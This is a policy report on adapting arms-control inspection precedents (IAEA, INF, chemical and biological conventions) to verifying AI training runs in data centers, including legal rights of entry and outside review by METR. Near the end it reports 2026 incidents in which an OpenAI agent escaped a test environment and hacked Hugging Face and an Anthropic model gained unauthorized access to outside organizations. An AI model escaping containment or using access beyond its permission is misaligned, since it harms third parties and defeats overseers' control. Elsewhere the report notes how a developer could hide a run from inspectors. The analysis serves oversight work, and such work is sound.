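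Inspectors need both rough and precise measurements because an owner could steal in two ways. Suppose a store holds 100 cans with 2 kilograms of plutonium in each, and the owner wants 8 kilograms, the amount the IAEA treats as enough for one weapon. If the owner takes four whole cans, a simple count will show it. If the owner takes 100 grams from each of 80 cans, the count is still right, but precise measurement of two cans chosen at random has a 96% chance of including one that is short:

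1 − (20/100 × 19/99) ≈ 0.96.

Baker defends relying on accounts written by the party under suspicion, arguing that a detailed false account is easier to disprove than a vague one. Syria, for example, bought large quantities of the mineral barite between 2002 and 2006 and told the IAEA that it was for shielding hospital radiation rooms, but its stated use in the shipping documents was filtering acid. The IAEA later concluded that Syria had very likely been building a secret reactor. A chip seller's invoice could similarly contradict a data center owner's account.

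### The customers' agents at West Valley

Some of the IAEA's methods began as commercial practice. *Lessons Learned in International Safeguards* (Ehinger and Johnson, 2009) traces them to a plant in West Valley, New York, where the company Nuclear Fuel Services separated plutonium and uranium from used reactor fuel. In 1969 the plant became the first of its kind that IAEA inspectors visited.

Power companies sent their fuel to West Valley, and the financial settlement depended on how much material the plant recovered, so they usually hired their own agents to review the measurements. These agents often watched the important measurements and recorded the readings themselves, and sometimes had samples analyzed elsewhere. The US Atomic Energy Commission also kept an inspector at the site, who was partly a regulator and partly a customer's representative because the commission owned much of the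 fuel. IAEA inspectors modeled their procedures on this arrangement.

West Valley's customers watched the operator, whereas a verifier of AI training would want the operator to watch the customer. Both arrangements encourage good records because two companies with opposite interests in a number will both want to check it. The US government's plants at Hanford and Savannah River, which served its weapons program, were outside both IAEA inspection and the domestic controls that applied to West Valley. A private plant with customers was easier to check than a plant whose owner used everything it produced.

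### Two hours' notice at the centrifuge hall

Commercial secrecy was a harder problem at plants that enrich uranium. Gas centrifuges can make reactor fuel or, if rearranged, material for bombs, so inspectors want to see how the machines are connected. The operator doesn't want them to learn how the machines work, for commercial reasons and because the design would help another country build a bomb.

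In the early 1980s, six countries with centrifuge technology (the United States, Britain, West Germany, the Netherlands, Japan and Australia) met with the IAEA and its European counterpart, Euratom, to find a compromise on inspections, in talks known as the Hexapartite Safeguards Project. Under the main bargain, as Laughter (2009) explains in *Profile of World Uranium Enrichment Programs*, inspectors can ask to enter a centrifuge hall at random times without warning, and the operator must let them in within two hours. The negotiators judged that two hours was long enough to cover proprietary equipment but too short to remove all evidence of illicit enrichment.

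The participants also decided to focus on the production of bomb-grade uranium, which they considered a greater danger than the theft of reactor fuel. This narrowed what inspectors needed to see, so they could use radiation measurements and seals without learning how a centrifuge was built.

Such plants have very different owners. Laughter's list for 2009 includes Urenco, a commercial company with plants in several countries, Iran's atomic energy organization, and the Brazilian navy. Ownership was moving toward multinational companies so quickly that Laughter thought later editions might have to be arranged by company instead of by country. British Nuclear Fuels began the centrifuge plant at Capenhurst in England, and Urenco took full ownership in 1993. Inspectors' access there rests on an agreement with the British government, so it doesn't depend on who owns the plant.

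Owners cared whether their competitors faced the same inspections. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires safeguards only in countries without nuclear weapons, and those countries feared that their nuclear industries would be at a disadvantage. According to Baker, the nuclear-armed states eased this concern by volunteering their own commercial plants for safeguards. An AI agreement that covered only rented data centers would draw the same complaint from developers that rent, and would give them a reason to build their own.

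### Instruments that belong to the operator

An inspector who relies on the plant's own instruments has to know that the owner hasn't adjusted them. Checking this is called authentication. Baker lists three methods: putting seals or cameras on the equipment, protecting the data so that changes can be detected, and testing the instrument on material with a known value.

The hardest case has been the Rokkasho Reprocessing Plant in northern Japan, which belongs to Japan Nuclear Fuel Limited. Its designers planned for it to process 800 tonnes of used fuel a year. A small German plant at Karlsruhe got about 300 kilograms of plutonium from 30 tonnes of fuel a year, so at the same ratio Rokkasho would produce about 8,000 kilograms. One weapon's worth, by the IAEA's measure, is

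8 ÷ 8,000 = 0.1%

of a year's production. Even a very accurate set of accounts could be wrong by that much. A verifier looking for one large training run among all of OpenAI's chips has a similar problem.

The IAEA therefore needed to follow the liquid through the plant instead of relying only on yearly totals. From 1988 to 1992, more than 50 experts from five countries, the IAEA and the European Commission met to work out how. They preferred that the IAEA install its own instruments, but accepted that it would sometimes have to use the operator's because space and money were limited. In those cases, the IAEA had to be able to authenticate the instruments.

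Ehinger and Johnson describe how the IAEA decided how closely to check the calibration of each tank, which establishes how much liquid an instrument reading represents. The operator had to calibrate hundreds of tanks, and the IAEA decided that slightly fewer than 100 mattered for safeguards. For the less important of these, it did its own calculations from the operator's data. For more important tanks, inspectors watched at least one calibration and recorded the data themselves. For the most important, they fully inspected three calibrations. Data center inspectors could use the same approach for power meters, accepting the operator's readings for an office building and attending every test of the meter on the main computing hall.

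The IAEA's early involvement at Rokkasho prevented some problems, but not all. During testing, air collected under metal sheaths in the tank where the first accurate measurement is made and distorted the pressure readings. The operator had to cut the sheaths away at great cost. At Tokai, an older Japanese plant, the IAEA had little or no say in the design. It wanted a system that would take samples without an inspector present, but concluded that installing the system in the existing plant would be too intrusive and expensive. Both cases support fitting network taps and meters while a data center is under construction.

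At Karlsruhe, pens drew the levels of 25 tanks on moving strips of paper. Inspectors could see from these charts at a glance what the plant was doing, whereas at later plants they had to search databases. The IAEA could not authenticate the charts, but the operator would have had to falsify many of them by hand and keep them consistent. An AI developer's logs are all digital, and a single program could alter thousands of them consistently.

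Chew, Nakajima and colleagues describe how the IAEA, Japan's safeguards office and the operator divide ownership and maintenance of the safeguards equipment at J-MOX, a fuel plant beside Rokkasho. Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority reports that the IAEA and Japan have jointly run a laboratory at Rokkasho since 2005, so samples don't have to leave the site. Sensitive drawings can also stay there, in a room that both the IAEA and the state have sealed. This suggests that a data center's operator could own the meter if the verifier had tested and sealed it and could return to test it again.

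### The building next door

The IAEA's record at declared plants is good. Baker found no case of a state attempting to divert enough material for a weapon from a plant under the standard safeguards agreement. However, Iraq, Iran, Libya and Syria all built secret facilities while under such agreements, and the IAEA's routine checks missed them. Part of Iraq's program was in buildings next to ones that inspectors visited.

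After the discovery of Iraq's nuclear weapons program in 1991, the IAEA negotiated a stronger agreement, the Additional Protocol. It requires states to declare more buildings, including non-nuclear ones on the same site as a nuclear plant, and allows inspectors to take samples at almost any location. The IAEA still depends heavily on tips from national intelligence agencies to know where to look. According to IAEA (2025), inspectors found man-made uranium particles at three undeclared sites in Iran in 2019 and 2020, but did not visit a fourth because earlier clearing and leveling had left nothing worth checking.

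The Iraqi case shows the risk of limiting data center inspections to one company's property. At a leased campus, the hall next door may have a different landlord and tenant on paper but share the same fiber cables, so an inspector should be able to ask about both halls.

If a state stops cooperating altogether, the ownership of individual plants makes no difference. Iran stopped sending accounts to the IAEA after military attacks on its nuclear facilities in 2025. The agency had received none by early September, and the two inspections it reported for late August were both at the Bushehr power plant (IAEA, 2025).

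### The gates of Votkinsk and Magna

Soviet and American negotiators tried to protect factory secrets by keeping inspectors outside. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned both countries' ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, each country could station up to 30 inspectors at one of the other's plants, around the clock, for up to 13 years. The inspectors could watch the gates and patrol the perimeter, but not enter the plant.

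The Soviet plant, at Votkinsk, was state-owned. It had assembled the SS-20, which the treaty banned, and still assembled the SS-25, which the treaty allowed. The two missiles had similar first stages and traveled in similar railcars. One difference was the length of the second stage, 2.87 meters on the SS-20 and 3.07 meters on the SS-25. The US therefore wanted to X-ray the railcars as they left the plant. Its inspectors could also have a missile canister opened eight times a year, at times they chose.

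Those eight openings were a useful deterrent. If the plant had shipped 40 missiles in a year and five were illegal, inspectors opening eight at random would have had about a 69% chance of finding at least one of the five.

The American plant, at Magna, Utah, belonged to the Hercules Corporation, a private company. It had made rocket motors for the banned Pershing II missile until 1987. The Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Preparations for INF Portal Monitoring Inspections* calls it the only US defense plant that Soviet personnel ever inspected continuously. Unlike Votkinsk, it made no missile that inspectors had to distinguish from a similar banned one. The US designated it so that both sides would have a plant under inspection.

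Hercules was still using the plant, and 400 to 500 vehicles went in and out each week. The US government worked with the company to put a nine-foot fence around the 185 acres and built a single road for vehicles large enough to carry a Pershing II first stage. Soviet inspectors stopped those vehicles and measured the cargo with a tape and a fixed rod, according to the Federation of American Scientists. At first they looked for anything longer than 3.68 meters and wider than 1.02 meters. Smaller cargo could leave without the inspectors learning anything about Hercules's other products.

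Hercules, the private owner, needed more preparation than the treaty suggests. According to the Federation of American Scientists, its employees and managers received training on the treaty and on security, and American escorts accompanied the Soviet inspectors. The general in charge of the US inspection agency praised the company's cooperation "after a difficult start". The US also used private staff as inspectors at Votkinsk, where up to 23 of its 30 people worked for a contractor, Hughes Technical Services, supervised by government officers.

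The most serious dispute was over the US X-ray system. It was ready in early 1990, but Soviet officials objected to the operating procedures, the safety rules and the storage of the magnetic tapes. On March 1, a railcar carrying a missile came out of the plant. According to the Federation of American Scientists, both sides agreed to keep it in a building on the American compound, where US inspectors watched it for more than a week. On March 9, Soviet officials sent it on without an X-ray, followed by two more missiles, though they let the Americans open the first canister and look inside. The US secretary of state protested, experts from both countries spent five days at the plant, and the X-rays began by the end of the month.

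The Soviet side had accepted the X-ray machine in the treaty but still objected to how the data would be stored. Similar disputes seem even more likely over a tap on a data center's network. The railcar inspections also show the value of a fallback. When the X-ray method failed because of the dispute, the inspectors could still measure the car, keep it in sight and look inside.

Monitoring under the INF Treaty ended on May 31, 2001. Disarmament Diplomacy's *INF Treaty Inspection Regime Successfully Concluded* (2001) gives a total of 1,391 inspections of all kinds, 851 by the US and 540 by Russia. Interfax's *RF, US Military Observers Hold Last Rotation Under INF Treaty* (2001) gives 440 for Russia, but the figure of 540 is consistent with Disarmament Diplomacy's total.

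A later treaty, START, kept Americans at Votkinsk until December 2009. Its successor, New START, dropped gate monitoring, reportedly because it was expensive and not very useful. Watching one factory also gives no assurance about the others. From 2014 to 2018, the US repeatedly found Russia in violation of the INF Treaty over a ground-launched cruise missile, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*.

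Ownership made little difference to the inspectors' rights at the two gates, because each government had promised access to the plant in its country. Location could matter more. *Implementing the INF-Treaty* points out that many of the missiles were in third countries. Although only the US and the Soviet Union were parties to the treaty, inspections there also needed the host countries' consent. Inspecting an American developer's training run in a data center abroad could require the same consent.

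### Chemical plants declare by site

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, reaches much further into private industry, because ordinary companies make chemicals that are also ingredients of weapons. Thiodiglycol, for example, is used in ink and can be turned into mustard gas. The convention's inspectors work for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague.

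The convention's Verification Annex groups chemicals into schedules by how dangerous they are and how widely they are used for legitimate purposes. For most scheduled chemicals that industry uses, a lower quantity threshold triggers a declaration and a higher one opens the site to routine inspection.

| Chemicals | Declaration above (per year) | Routine inspection above (per year) |
|---|---|---|
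| Schedule 2, most toxic chemicals | 100 kilograms | 1 tonne |
| Schedule 2, ingredients | 1 tonne | 10 tonnes |
| Schedule 3 | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
| Most other organic chemicals | 200 tonnes | 200 tonnes |

An AI law could also use two thresholds, for instance by requiring a declaration at 10^25 operations and allowing inspections at 10^26. This would limit the burden of a low reporting threshold.

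These declarations are made by plant site, which the annex defines as one or more plants in one place "under one operational control". The state must give the site's location and the name of its owner or operating company, but the company's total production doesn't affect whether a site must be declared. A company that made 25 tonnes of a Schedule 3 chemical at each of three sites, 75 tonnes in all, would have nothing to declare, while a company that made 31 tonnes in a single plant would have to declare it.

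This approach suits data centers with complicated ownership. If one company owned the building, another owned the chips and a partner ran the site, the declaration would be based on the partner's control of operations. Colossus II would count as one site whether xAI or Anthropic was using it. The rule would still apply if a developer leased the site or a cloud company had many customers there.

Site-based declarations have the same disadvantage as the cluster rule in the rescinded US order, because one training run can cross several sites. Governments would need declarations for each site to find the machines and declarations from each developer to add up the computing used in a run.

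### Managed access and the warrant

Managed access means inspection rules that let a site shield secrets while still answering the inspector's question. The Verification Annex gives its fullest list of such measures for challenge inspections, which one government can request at almost any place in another's territory. The host may:

- remove sensitive papers and cover equipment
- log off computers and turn off displays
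- limit chemical analysis to whether particular listed chemicals are present
- let inspectors choose a certain number of buildings at random instead of visiting all of them
- admit only some of the inspectors to a sensitive area.

A host that restricts access must make every reasonable effort to show in some other way that it is obeying the convention.

Most of these ideas could transfer to a data center. A test that reports only whether a listed chemical is present resembles Cankaya's isolated clusters, which would release only a very short result. Inspectors could choose server racks at random, as they do buildings. But logging off the computers, which doesn't hinder the inspection of a chemical plant, would hide most of what an AI inspector needs to see.

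The convention also recognizes that a government may have constitutional limits on searching private property. Under the 1998 US law that carries out the convention, officials must first ask the owner, operator or person in charge of the premises for consent, which they can refuse without giving a reason. If they refuse, the government needs an administrative warrant for a routine inspection, which doesn't require evidence of wrongdoing at that plant. For a challenge inspection, it needs a criminal warrant based on probable cause.

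The same law lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds and forbids inspectors from sending samples to laboratories outside the country. Other states can copy these exceptions, which protect government secrets as well as company ones. Inspectors did not visit a private US plant under the convention until 2000, three years after it took effect.

Private ownership thus added a step but did not give the owner a veto, because the government still had to provide access and could go to a judge if the company refused. The law allows an owner, an operator or someone else in charge to consent, so it also suits a site with several companies better than a rule that lets only the owner consent.

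In 2019 the OPCW carried out 241 industry inspections, 169 of them at sites in the last category of the table. Roughly 5,000 sites are open to inspection, so inspectors visit each one about once every 20 years on average, although they visit sites with more dangerous chemicals more often. Infrequent visits can deter a company that plans to spend years making a forbidden chemical, but they would be much less effective against a training run that lasts three months.

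The worst disputes under the convention have been with governments. Since 2014, for example, the OPCW has questioned whether Syria declared all of its weapons program. No government requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years, so the strongest form of managed access was tested only in exercises.

### The biological protocol that failed

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans germ weapons but has no inspectors. From 1995 to 2001, governments negotiated a protocol to add them. The final draft required states to declare certain sites, including biodefense laboratories, high-containment laboratories and some vaccine plants, whether public or private. Inspectors would make short visits to randomly chosen sites, and the host would decide how much they saw. A separate procedure allowed investigations of suspected violations.

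American drug companies objected strongly to routine visits. Their trade association, PhRMA, argued that visitors could learn trade secrets from the equipment, the growing conditions or the organisms. A chemical sample reveals what a plant makes, but someone who takes a living sample may also be able to grow the product. Companies also feared that the public would treat any visit as evidence that they were making weapons.

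The companies were thinking of the Russian visits to Pfizer plants in the US in 1994, which took place under a separate arrangement. One of the plants, at Vigo in Indiana, had begun as a government factory for biological bombs during the Second World War. It remained under suspicion even after the government gave it up and Pfizer used it to make antibiotics.

Supporters of the protocol replied that managed access already worked in chemical plants, and that drug companies routinely admitted inspectors from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). They could also point out that the draft let the host refuse to show sensitive areas. The FDA comparison was only partly convincing, because FDA staff face prosecution in US courts if they leak trade secrets, while a foreign inspector who had gone home would be harder to punish.

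In July 2001 the US government rejected the draft inspection protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention. It argued that the visits would not catch a determined violator and would put both biodefense and business secrets at risk. More thorough visits would have caught more violations but also exposed more secrets. Critics said the US had helped to weaken the draft. Negotiators dropped it, and no agreement on inspections has replaced it.

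Private owners were only partly responsible for the defeat of the biological protocol, because the government also wanted to protect its own laboratories. But drug companies never supported the protocol the way chemical companies supported the chemical weapons convention. Chemical companies had taken part in trial inspections before that convention was complete, and their US trade association supported it. AI developers' views of an inspection method could matter as much, and a trial at a volunteer's data center would test their fears better than a general promise of confidentiality.

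### Testing the comparison with data centers

In a 2023 paper, Baker made the most detailed case for applying the nuclear record to AI. Baker considered only training on large numbers of specialized chips, with features built into the chips to help show what the chips had done. Baker then asked whether secrecy, cost or lack of precedent would be a bigger obstacle for AI than those nuclear negotiators had overcome.

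On secrecy, Baker notes that nearly all states have disclosed the locations of their nuclear energy plants, and that the US and the Soviet Union told each other where their missiles were. Under New START, inspectors counted warheads through a soft cover that hid their design. The IAEA spent about $150 million on verification in 2022. Anthropic's original monthly rent at Colossus was more than eight times that amount.

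The strongest nuclear inspection systems all grew out of weaker ones. IAEA safeguards at first covered only research and experimental reactors, then expanded to all declared plants, and later added searches for undeclared ones. An AI agreement might similarly begin with sites where a developer and a separate operator both keep records, then expand to sites where one company fills both roles. Writing that expansion into the first agreement could avoid delays, because changes to nuclear safeguards took years longer when they needed new ratifications.

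Baker's optimism depends on someone first developing secure, affordable ways to check chips without exposing their users' secrets. The attacks on attestation in 2025 and 2026, which came after the paper, make that look harder at a site the prover controls. Baker also acknowledges that the best nuclear systems have faced few serious attempts at cheating, and that undetected cheating would not appear in the record. Baker did most of the work under contract to OpenAI, which would be subject to such an agreement, but notes that the paper's views are not necessarily the company's.

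A later paper, *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), takes a more skeptical view. It argues that arms control relies on physical measurements that experts can check against objective standards, while AI has no comparable way to detect harmful behavior in advance. This objection is strong against a treaty about what a model might do, but weaker against a limit on training computation, because inspectors can count chips and measure electricity use. Even then, it is easier for inspectors to learn how much computing the machines could have done than what they actually did.

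AI training involves no material like uranium, which makes past activity much harder to investigate. Uranium enrichment scatters particles that inspectors can collect with a cloth years later, which is how the IAEA could challenge Iran about undeclared sites. Baker sees no obvious equivalent for AI. A data center that finished a secret training run last year and then wiped its disks might contain nothing unusual, so the verifier would need electricity records or hashes that left the site during the run.

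The compromise at the centrifuge halls, two hours' notice, would not work for training runs because a developer could remove digital evidence much faster than equipment. Two hours is too short to dismantle and clean a hall full of pipes. But over a 100-gigabit connection, a developer could move a one-terabyte model to another site in 80 seconds. It could also make encrypted disks unreadable by deleting the key. Any notice period long enough for a company to hide its trade secrets would also be long enough to hide a training run. Inspectors would therefore have to rely on a record that the operator could not change after the request arrived. Short-notice visits would remain useful for counting chips, which would still be there after two hours.

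Shared use is harder to handle in a data center than it was at West Valley. That plant processed fuel in short campaigns and reported to the customer at the end of each one, so the customer's agent knew whose material was in the pipes. Larger plants ran continuously, and the IAEA had to develop faster accounting for them. A cloud data center can run hundreds of customers' jobs at once and reassign a chip between them in minutes, so it has no clear breaks between customers. A developer's own site avoids much of this difficulty, but it also lacks customers' agents, who made West Valley's figures more reliable.

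Inspecting AI training may be more like inspecting biological facilities than uranium plants. A fermenter can make a vaccine or a weapon, its owner can clean it between jobs, and the organism an inspector would want to sample may be the company's most valuable secret. Much the same is true of a computing cluster and the model on it. But advanced chips would be easier to track than fermenters, which are common and made by many companies, because the most advanced chips come from a few factories that could record each one before it leaves.

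## Who can admit an inspector to a data center: legal powers, leases and current practice

Weapons inspectors could enter private factories because a treaty obliged the government to let them in. No treaty covers AI training, so an inspector who wants to see a data center needs a company's consent or an order under national law. Several companies may have to consent, because different companies can control the building, the machines and the records.

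| Permission needed for | Renting from a cloud company | Leasing a dedicated site | Owning and operating the site | Hyperscaler training its own models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building | Cloud company, perhaps its landlord | Operator, and the tenant for its own halls | Developer | Hyperscaler, perhaps its landlord |
| Machines | Cloud company | Tenant and operator, often the chip owner | Developer | Hyperscaler |
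| Power and rental records | Cloud company | Operator | Developer, or the utility for grid power | Hyperscaler, or the utility for grid power |
| Job logs | Cloud company and developer | Usually the developer | Developer | Hyperscaler |
| Code and data | Developer | Developer | Developer | Hyperscaler |
| Others who might cause delay | Customers sharing the machines | Landlord and lenders | Lenders, if any | Cloud customers |

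A developer that owns and runs its site can decide alone whether to admit an inspector. At a leased site, more companies can refuse, but partial consent is still useful. If the operator agrees and the tenant doesn't, the inspector may at least be able to read the power meters.

### Entering business premises in the United States

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution restricts government searches of businesses as well as homes. In 1975 a federal workplace safety inspector asked to see the working area of Barlow's, an electrical and plumbing company in Idaho. The owner turned the inspector away for lack of a warrant. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978) the Supreme Court sided with the owner, even though Congress had authorized such inspections.

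A warrant of this kind is fairly easy to get. The agency doesn't have to suspect the company of anything if it can show that it chose the site under a neutral, general plan for enforcing the law. Choosing at random from all clusters above a certain size would probably qualify. A judge can issue the warrant without telling the company, so the inspectors can arrive unannounced. The US uses a similar warrant for chemical-weapons inspections when an owner refuses entry.

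Inspectors can sometimes enter without a warrant if the industry is closely regulated and the law sets clear limits on their visits. The Supreme Court has kept this exception narrow. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), it said it had recognized only four such industries (liquor, firearms, mining and automobile junkyards) and declined to add hotels.

Few rules govern what happens inside data centers, so for now they look more like hotels than mines. But in *Donovan v. Dewey* (1981), a case about mines, the court said that new industries can also qualify for warrantless inspection. Its example was nuclear power, a new and dangerous industry that Congress might open to such inspection through a carefully designed program. A license for very large clusters that required regular inspections might therefore meet the test. California's SB 53 almost certainly would not, because it relies on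 what developers publish and report and gives nobody a right of entry.

These rules protect a cloud company and a developer equally. Ownership matters more when the inspector asks for consent, because a landlord usually can't consent on a tenant's behalf. The Supreme Court held in 1961 that a landlord could not consent to a police search of a rented house, and in 1964 that a hotel clerk could not consent to a search of a guest's room, even though hotel staff enter rooms to clean. Both were criminal cases about places where people slept, but the reasoning probably extends to a locked hall that Anthropic leases. A partner's technicians who enter to replace failed parts are in a similar position to the cleaners. The partner could still show an inspector what it controls itself, such as the generators.

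An agency also needs a statute that lets it inspect. The 2023 US order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that Congress has to renew periodically. As it stood then, section 705 let the president inspect the "premises or property" of any person when this was necessary to administer the act. That wording is broad enough to cover a landlord, a cloud company or a developer, but the order called only for reports from companies.

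### Getting records from a cloud company or from the developer

A government that can't easily enter a data center may still be able to demand its records. In *United States v. Miller* (1976), the Supreme Court held that a bank customer had no constitutional right to object when the government obtained the bank's own records about him. By the same reasoning, Anthropic would have little constitutional ground to object if an agency demanded SpaceX's invoices. The court narrowed the rule in 2018 for phone location records, but that decision was about tracking people and has less bearing on a company's chip rentals.

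Cloud customers get more protection from the Stored Communications Act of 1986, which covers companies that offer computer storage or processing to the public. With a subpoena, a written legal demand for records, an agency can get a customer's name and address, the times of its sessions, the types of service it used and how it paid. That is close to the billing record a verifier would want first. For more detailed records, such as how busy the chips were, the agency generally needs the customer's consent, or a warrant or court order in a criminal investigation. A regulator checking a routine report would have no crime to investigate, so it would generally need the customer's consent.

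The act also bars a cloud company from volunteering a customer's records to a government, with some exceptions, such as emergencies that threaten lives. A cloud company that noticed a suspicious training run could therefore break the law by reporting it to a US regulator. Heim and colleagues' plan for cloud companies to act as record keepers would need either a new statute or a contract in which the customer consents in advance. The act does allow a cloud company to give private auditors usage records, but not the customer's stored files, though the rental contract might forbid sharing the usage records too.

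One part of the act strongly helps the verifier. If the government asks, a cloud company must preserve its existing records for 90 days while the government seeks a court order, and the government can renew the request for another 90 days. The company doesn't have to tell its customer. If the government made such a request when Anthropic gave notice at Colossus, SpaceX would have to keep its existing logs at least until the 90-day notice period ended.

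A developer that runs its own site has no outside cloud company to preserve the logs, so the agency must ask the developer for them. US courts usually enforce a subpoena if the agency has authority over the subject and the demand is relevant and not too vague. A corporation can't refuse by claiming that its records would incriminate it. But it can ask a judge to review the demand first, which takes time and lets people in the company learn what the agency is looking for.

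That delay is worse for digital records than for paper ones. In *Patel*, the court held that hotels must have a chance to challenge a demand for their guest registers, but added that an officer who suspected tampering could guard the register until the hearing. A cluster's logs are much harder to guard than a paper register, because an administrator in another city might be able to delete them. Destroying records to obstruct an investigation is a crime, but a developer that is already hiding a training run may accept the risk of prosecution.

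An agency investigating a developer's private site could subpoena the electric utility and the chip seller instead. If the developer were Google, using its own TPUs, Google would also hold the chip records, so the utility might be the only outside party the agency could subpoena.

### What the European Commission can demand

The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission two main ways to investigate a general-purpose model. Article 91 lets it demand the developer's documentation and any other information it needs to judge whether the developer is complying. Article 92 lets it evaluate the model itself, either because that information is insufficient or to investigate a systemic risk. For these evaluations, it may appoint independent experts and request access "through APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code".

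Neither article gives the Commission a right to enter a building. By contrast, the EU's competition rules and its Digital Services Act, which governs large online platforms, both let Commission officials enter a company's premises and examine its records. Article 92 could perhaps be read to allow a remote connection to a training cluster, but it concerns the model, and an inspector who wanted to count chips or seal a meter would need the developer or operator to agree.

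The Commission can still ask about a site. According to Nemko, a company that tests and certifies products, developers of models with systemic risk must keep both the model and its physical infrastructure secure. Article 91 would let the Commission demand evidence of this, such as access records or an auditor's report on the building. The Commission could also ask for the job logs that a developer used to estimate its training computation. It can fine a developer for an incomplete or misleading answer.

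All of these demands go to the model's "provider", which in the AI Act means the developer. Training Claude on Amazon's chips does not make Amazon its provider, so Article 91 gives the Commission no direct claim on Amazon's records of that training. Anthropic would have to request them and pass them on. EU law therefore treats developers that rent data centers almost the same as those that own them, and the cloud company's independent records go unused unless someone volunteers them.

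A right of entry would also be of little use at sites outside the EU. Commission officials have no power to search Colossus or Amazon's Indiana campus, which are in the United States. The Commission's influence over an American developer comes from its ability to fine the company and keep its models off the European market, whoever owns the data center.

### The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

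The Commission could not use these powers until August 2026. By then, according to Tech Policy Press, developers' obligations had applied for a year. The Commission's first serious test concerns incidents that summer, when an OpenAI agent (a model working on a task by itself) escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorized access to three outside organizations.

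Both companies first gave the Commission's AI Office documents voluntarily. The office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information in October, according to the Euronews reporting cited by Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, said the requests covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. Security includes whether a model runs in an environment it can't break out of. These questions relate more closely to a data center's operations than questions about a finished chatbot do, but the Commission still sent them to the developers in writing.

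As of early December 2026, the European Commission had not opened a formal investigation of OpenAI or Anthropic. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the Commission could open one that month or in January. The Commission told Bloomberg only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

The companies may have a defense in Article 2(8) of the AI Act, which exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. Lawyers have questioned whether the Act covers these incidents at all, since both happened during tests. Bloomberg's sources disagree and say the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but that may not settle the matter, because the agents reached real organizations during tests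 that the companies meant to be contained.

The dispute could matter more for verifying training runs than for the hacking incidents. If the exemption covers everything before release, the Commission might be unable to ask about a run in progress or a model that the developer never releases. That reading is hard to reconcile with the developer's duty to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross 10^25 operations, because the developer can learn this well before release. The Commission therefore has a reasonable argument that at least some obligations begin during training, regardless of who owns the machines.

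### What landlords, lenders and operators can permit

A commercial lease usually gives the tenant exclusive use of its space and lets the landlord enter for limited purposes, such as repairs and emergencies. Lenders often reserve a right to inspect the property that secures their loan. These rights protect the property's value and rarely let the landlord or lender bring in a third party to examine what the tenant is computing.

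The Theseus announcement did not include the leases, so readers can't tell from it whether Theseus could admit a government inspector over Anthropic's objection, or whether Anthropic could insist on admitting one if Theseus objected. Dina reports that Macquarie's funds and GIC will supply most of the equity for each project. If other investors supply the rest, the answer might differ from site to site.

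Lenders could complicate an inspection of the chips. Dina mentions a $35 billion loan to lease chips at five data centers. Reading serial numbers would pose little threat to the lender's collateral. But removing a chip for testing, as Shavit proposed, might breach a promise to the lender to keep the equipment in place, and could then require that lender's approval at all five sites.

A law can settle these questions before anyone signs a contract, as one does for banks in the EU. Since January 2025, the Digital Operational Resilience Act has required a bank's contracts with outside technology suppliers for critical services to grant the bank and its regulator "unrestricted rights of access, inspection and audit". If an inspection would affect a supplier's other customers, the parties can agree on a different way to provide the same assurance. European financial regulators can also directly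 inspect the premises of the suppliers they list as most important. In November 2025 they listed the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

So some cloud companies that supply AI developers have already accepted inspectors for other reasons. The banking rules are meant to keep financial services running and don't authorize anyone to check a training run. But an AI law could require a similar clause in every large compute lease, binding the operator, the chip owner and the lender. The clause would be cheapest to add to new leases, such as those for Theseus's planned sites. A developer with its own data center has no such lease, so the law would have to directly require it to admit inspectors.

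### What outside reviewers get to see

Outsiders get their deepest access today by invitation. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes an early 2026 trial in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning. The four include a company that rents nearly all of its data center capacity and others that own large data centers, but the kind of access they gave did not evidently differ.

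Reviewers can make substantive criticisms by reading a company's documents. In its review of Claude Opus 4.6's sabotage risks, METR (2026) read an unredacted report and judged whether Anthropic's deletions from the public version were justified. In May, METR (2026) found that another Anthropic report did not support its conclusion that the risk of catastrophe from AI automating research was very low. For instance, Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". METR still agreed with the conclusion because of other evidence.

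METR's October review was based on narrower access. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. The public can read only a redacted version. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but did neither. The reviewers called their work relatively lightweight.

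Anthropic has since offered more, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team would have access similar to an employee's. InternetUA, a Ukrainian news site, reports that six researchers receive company laptops, office space and internal tools, and that Anthropic compares them to the inspectors regulators place in large banks. Anthropic gave up its veto over publication but can require redactions in certain categories, including model architecture.

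Unlike bank inspectors, however, who have legal authority, METR is there because Anthropic invited it. The company can also keep a great deal from the public. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, not only the categories it had announced three weeks earlier. It removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that the details could help competitors, though METR could disclose that this had happened. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, METR agreed that the catastrophic risks were low but thought Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

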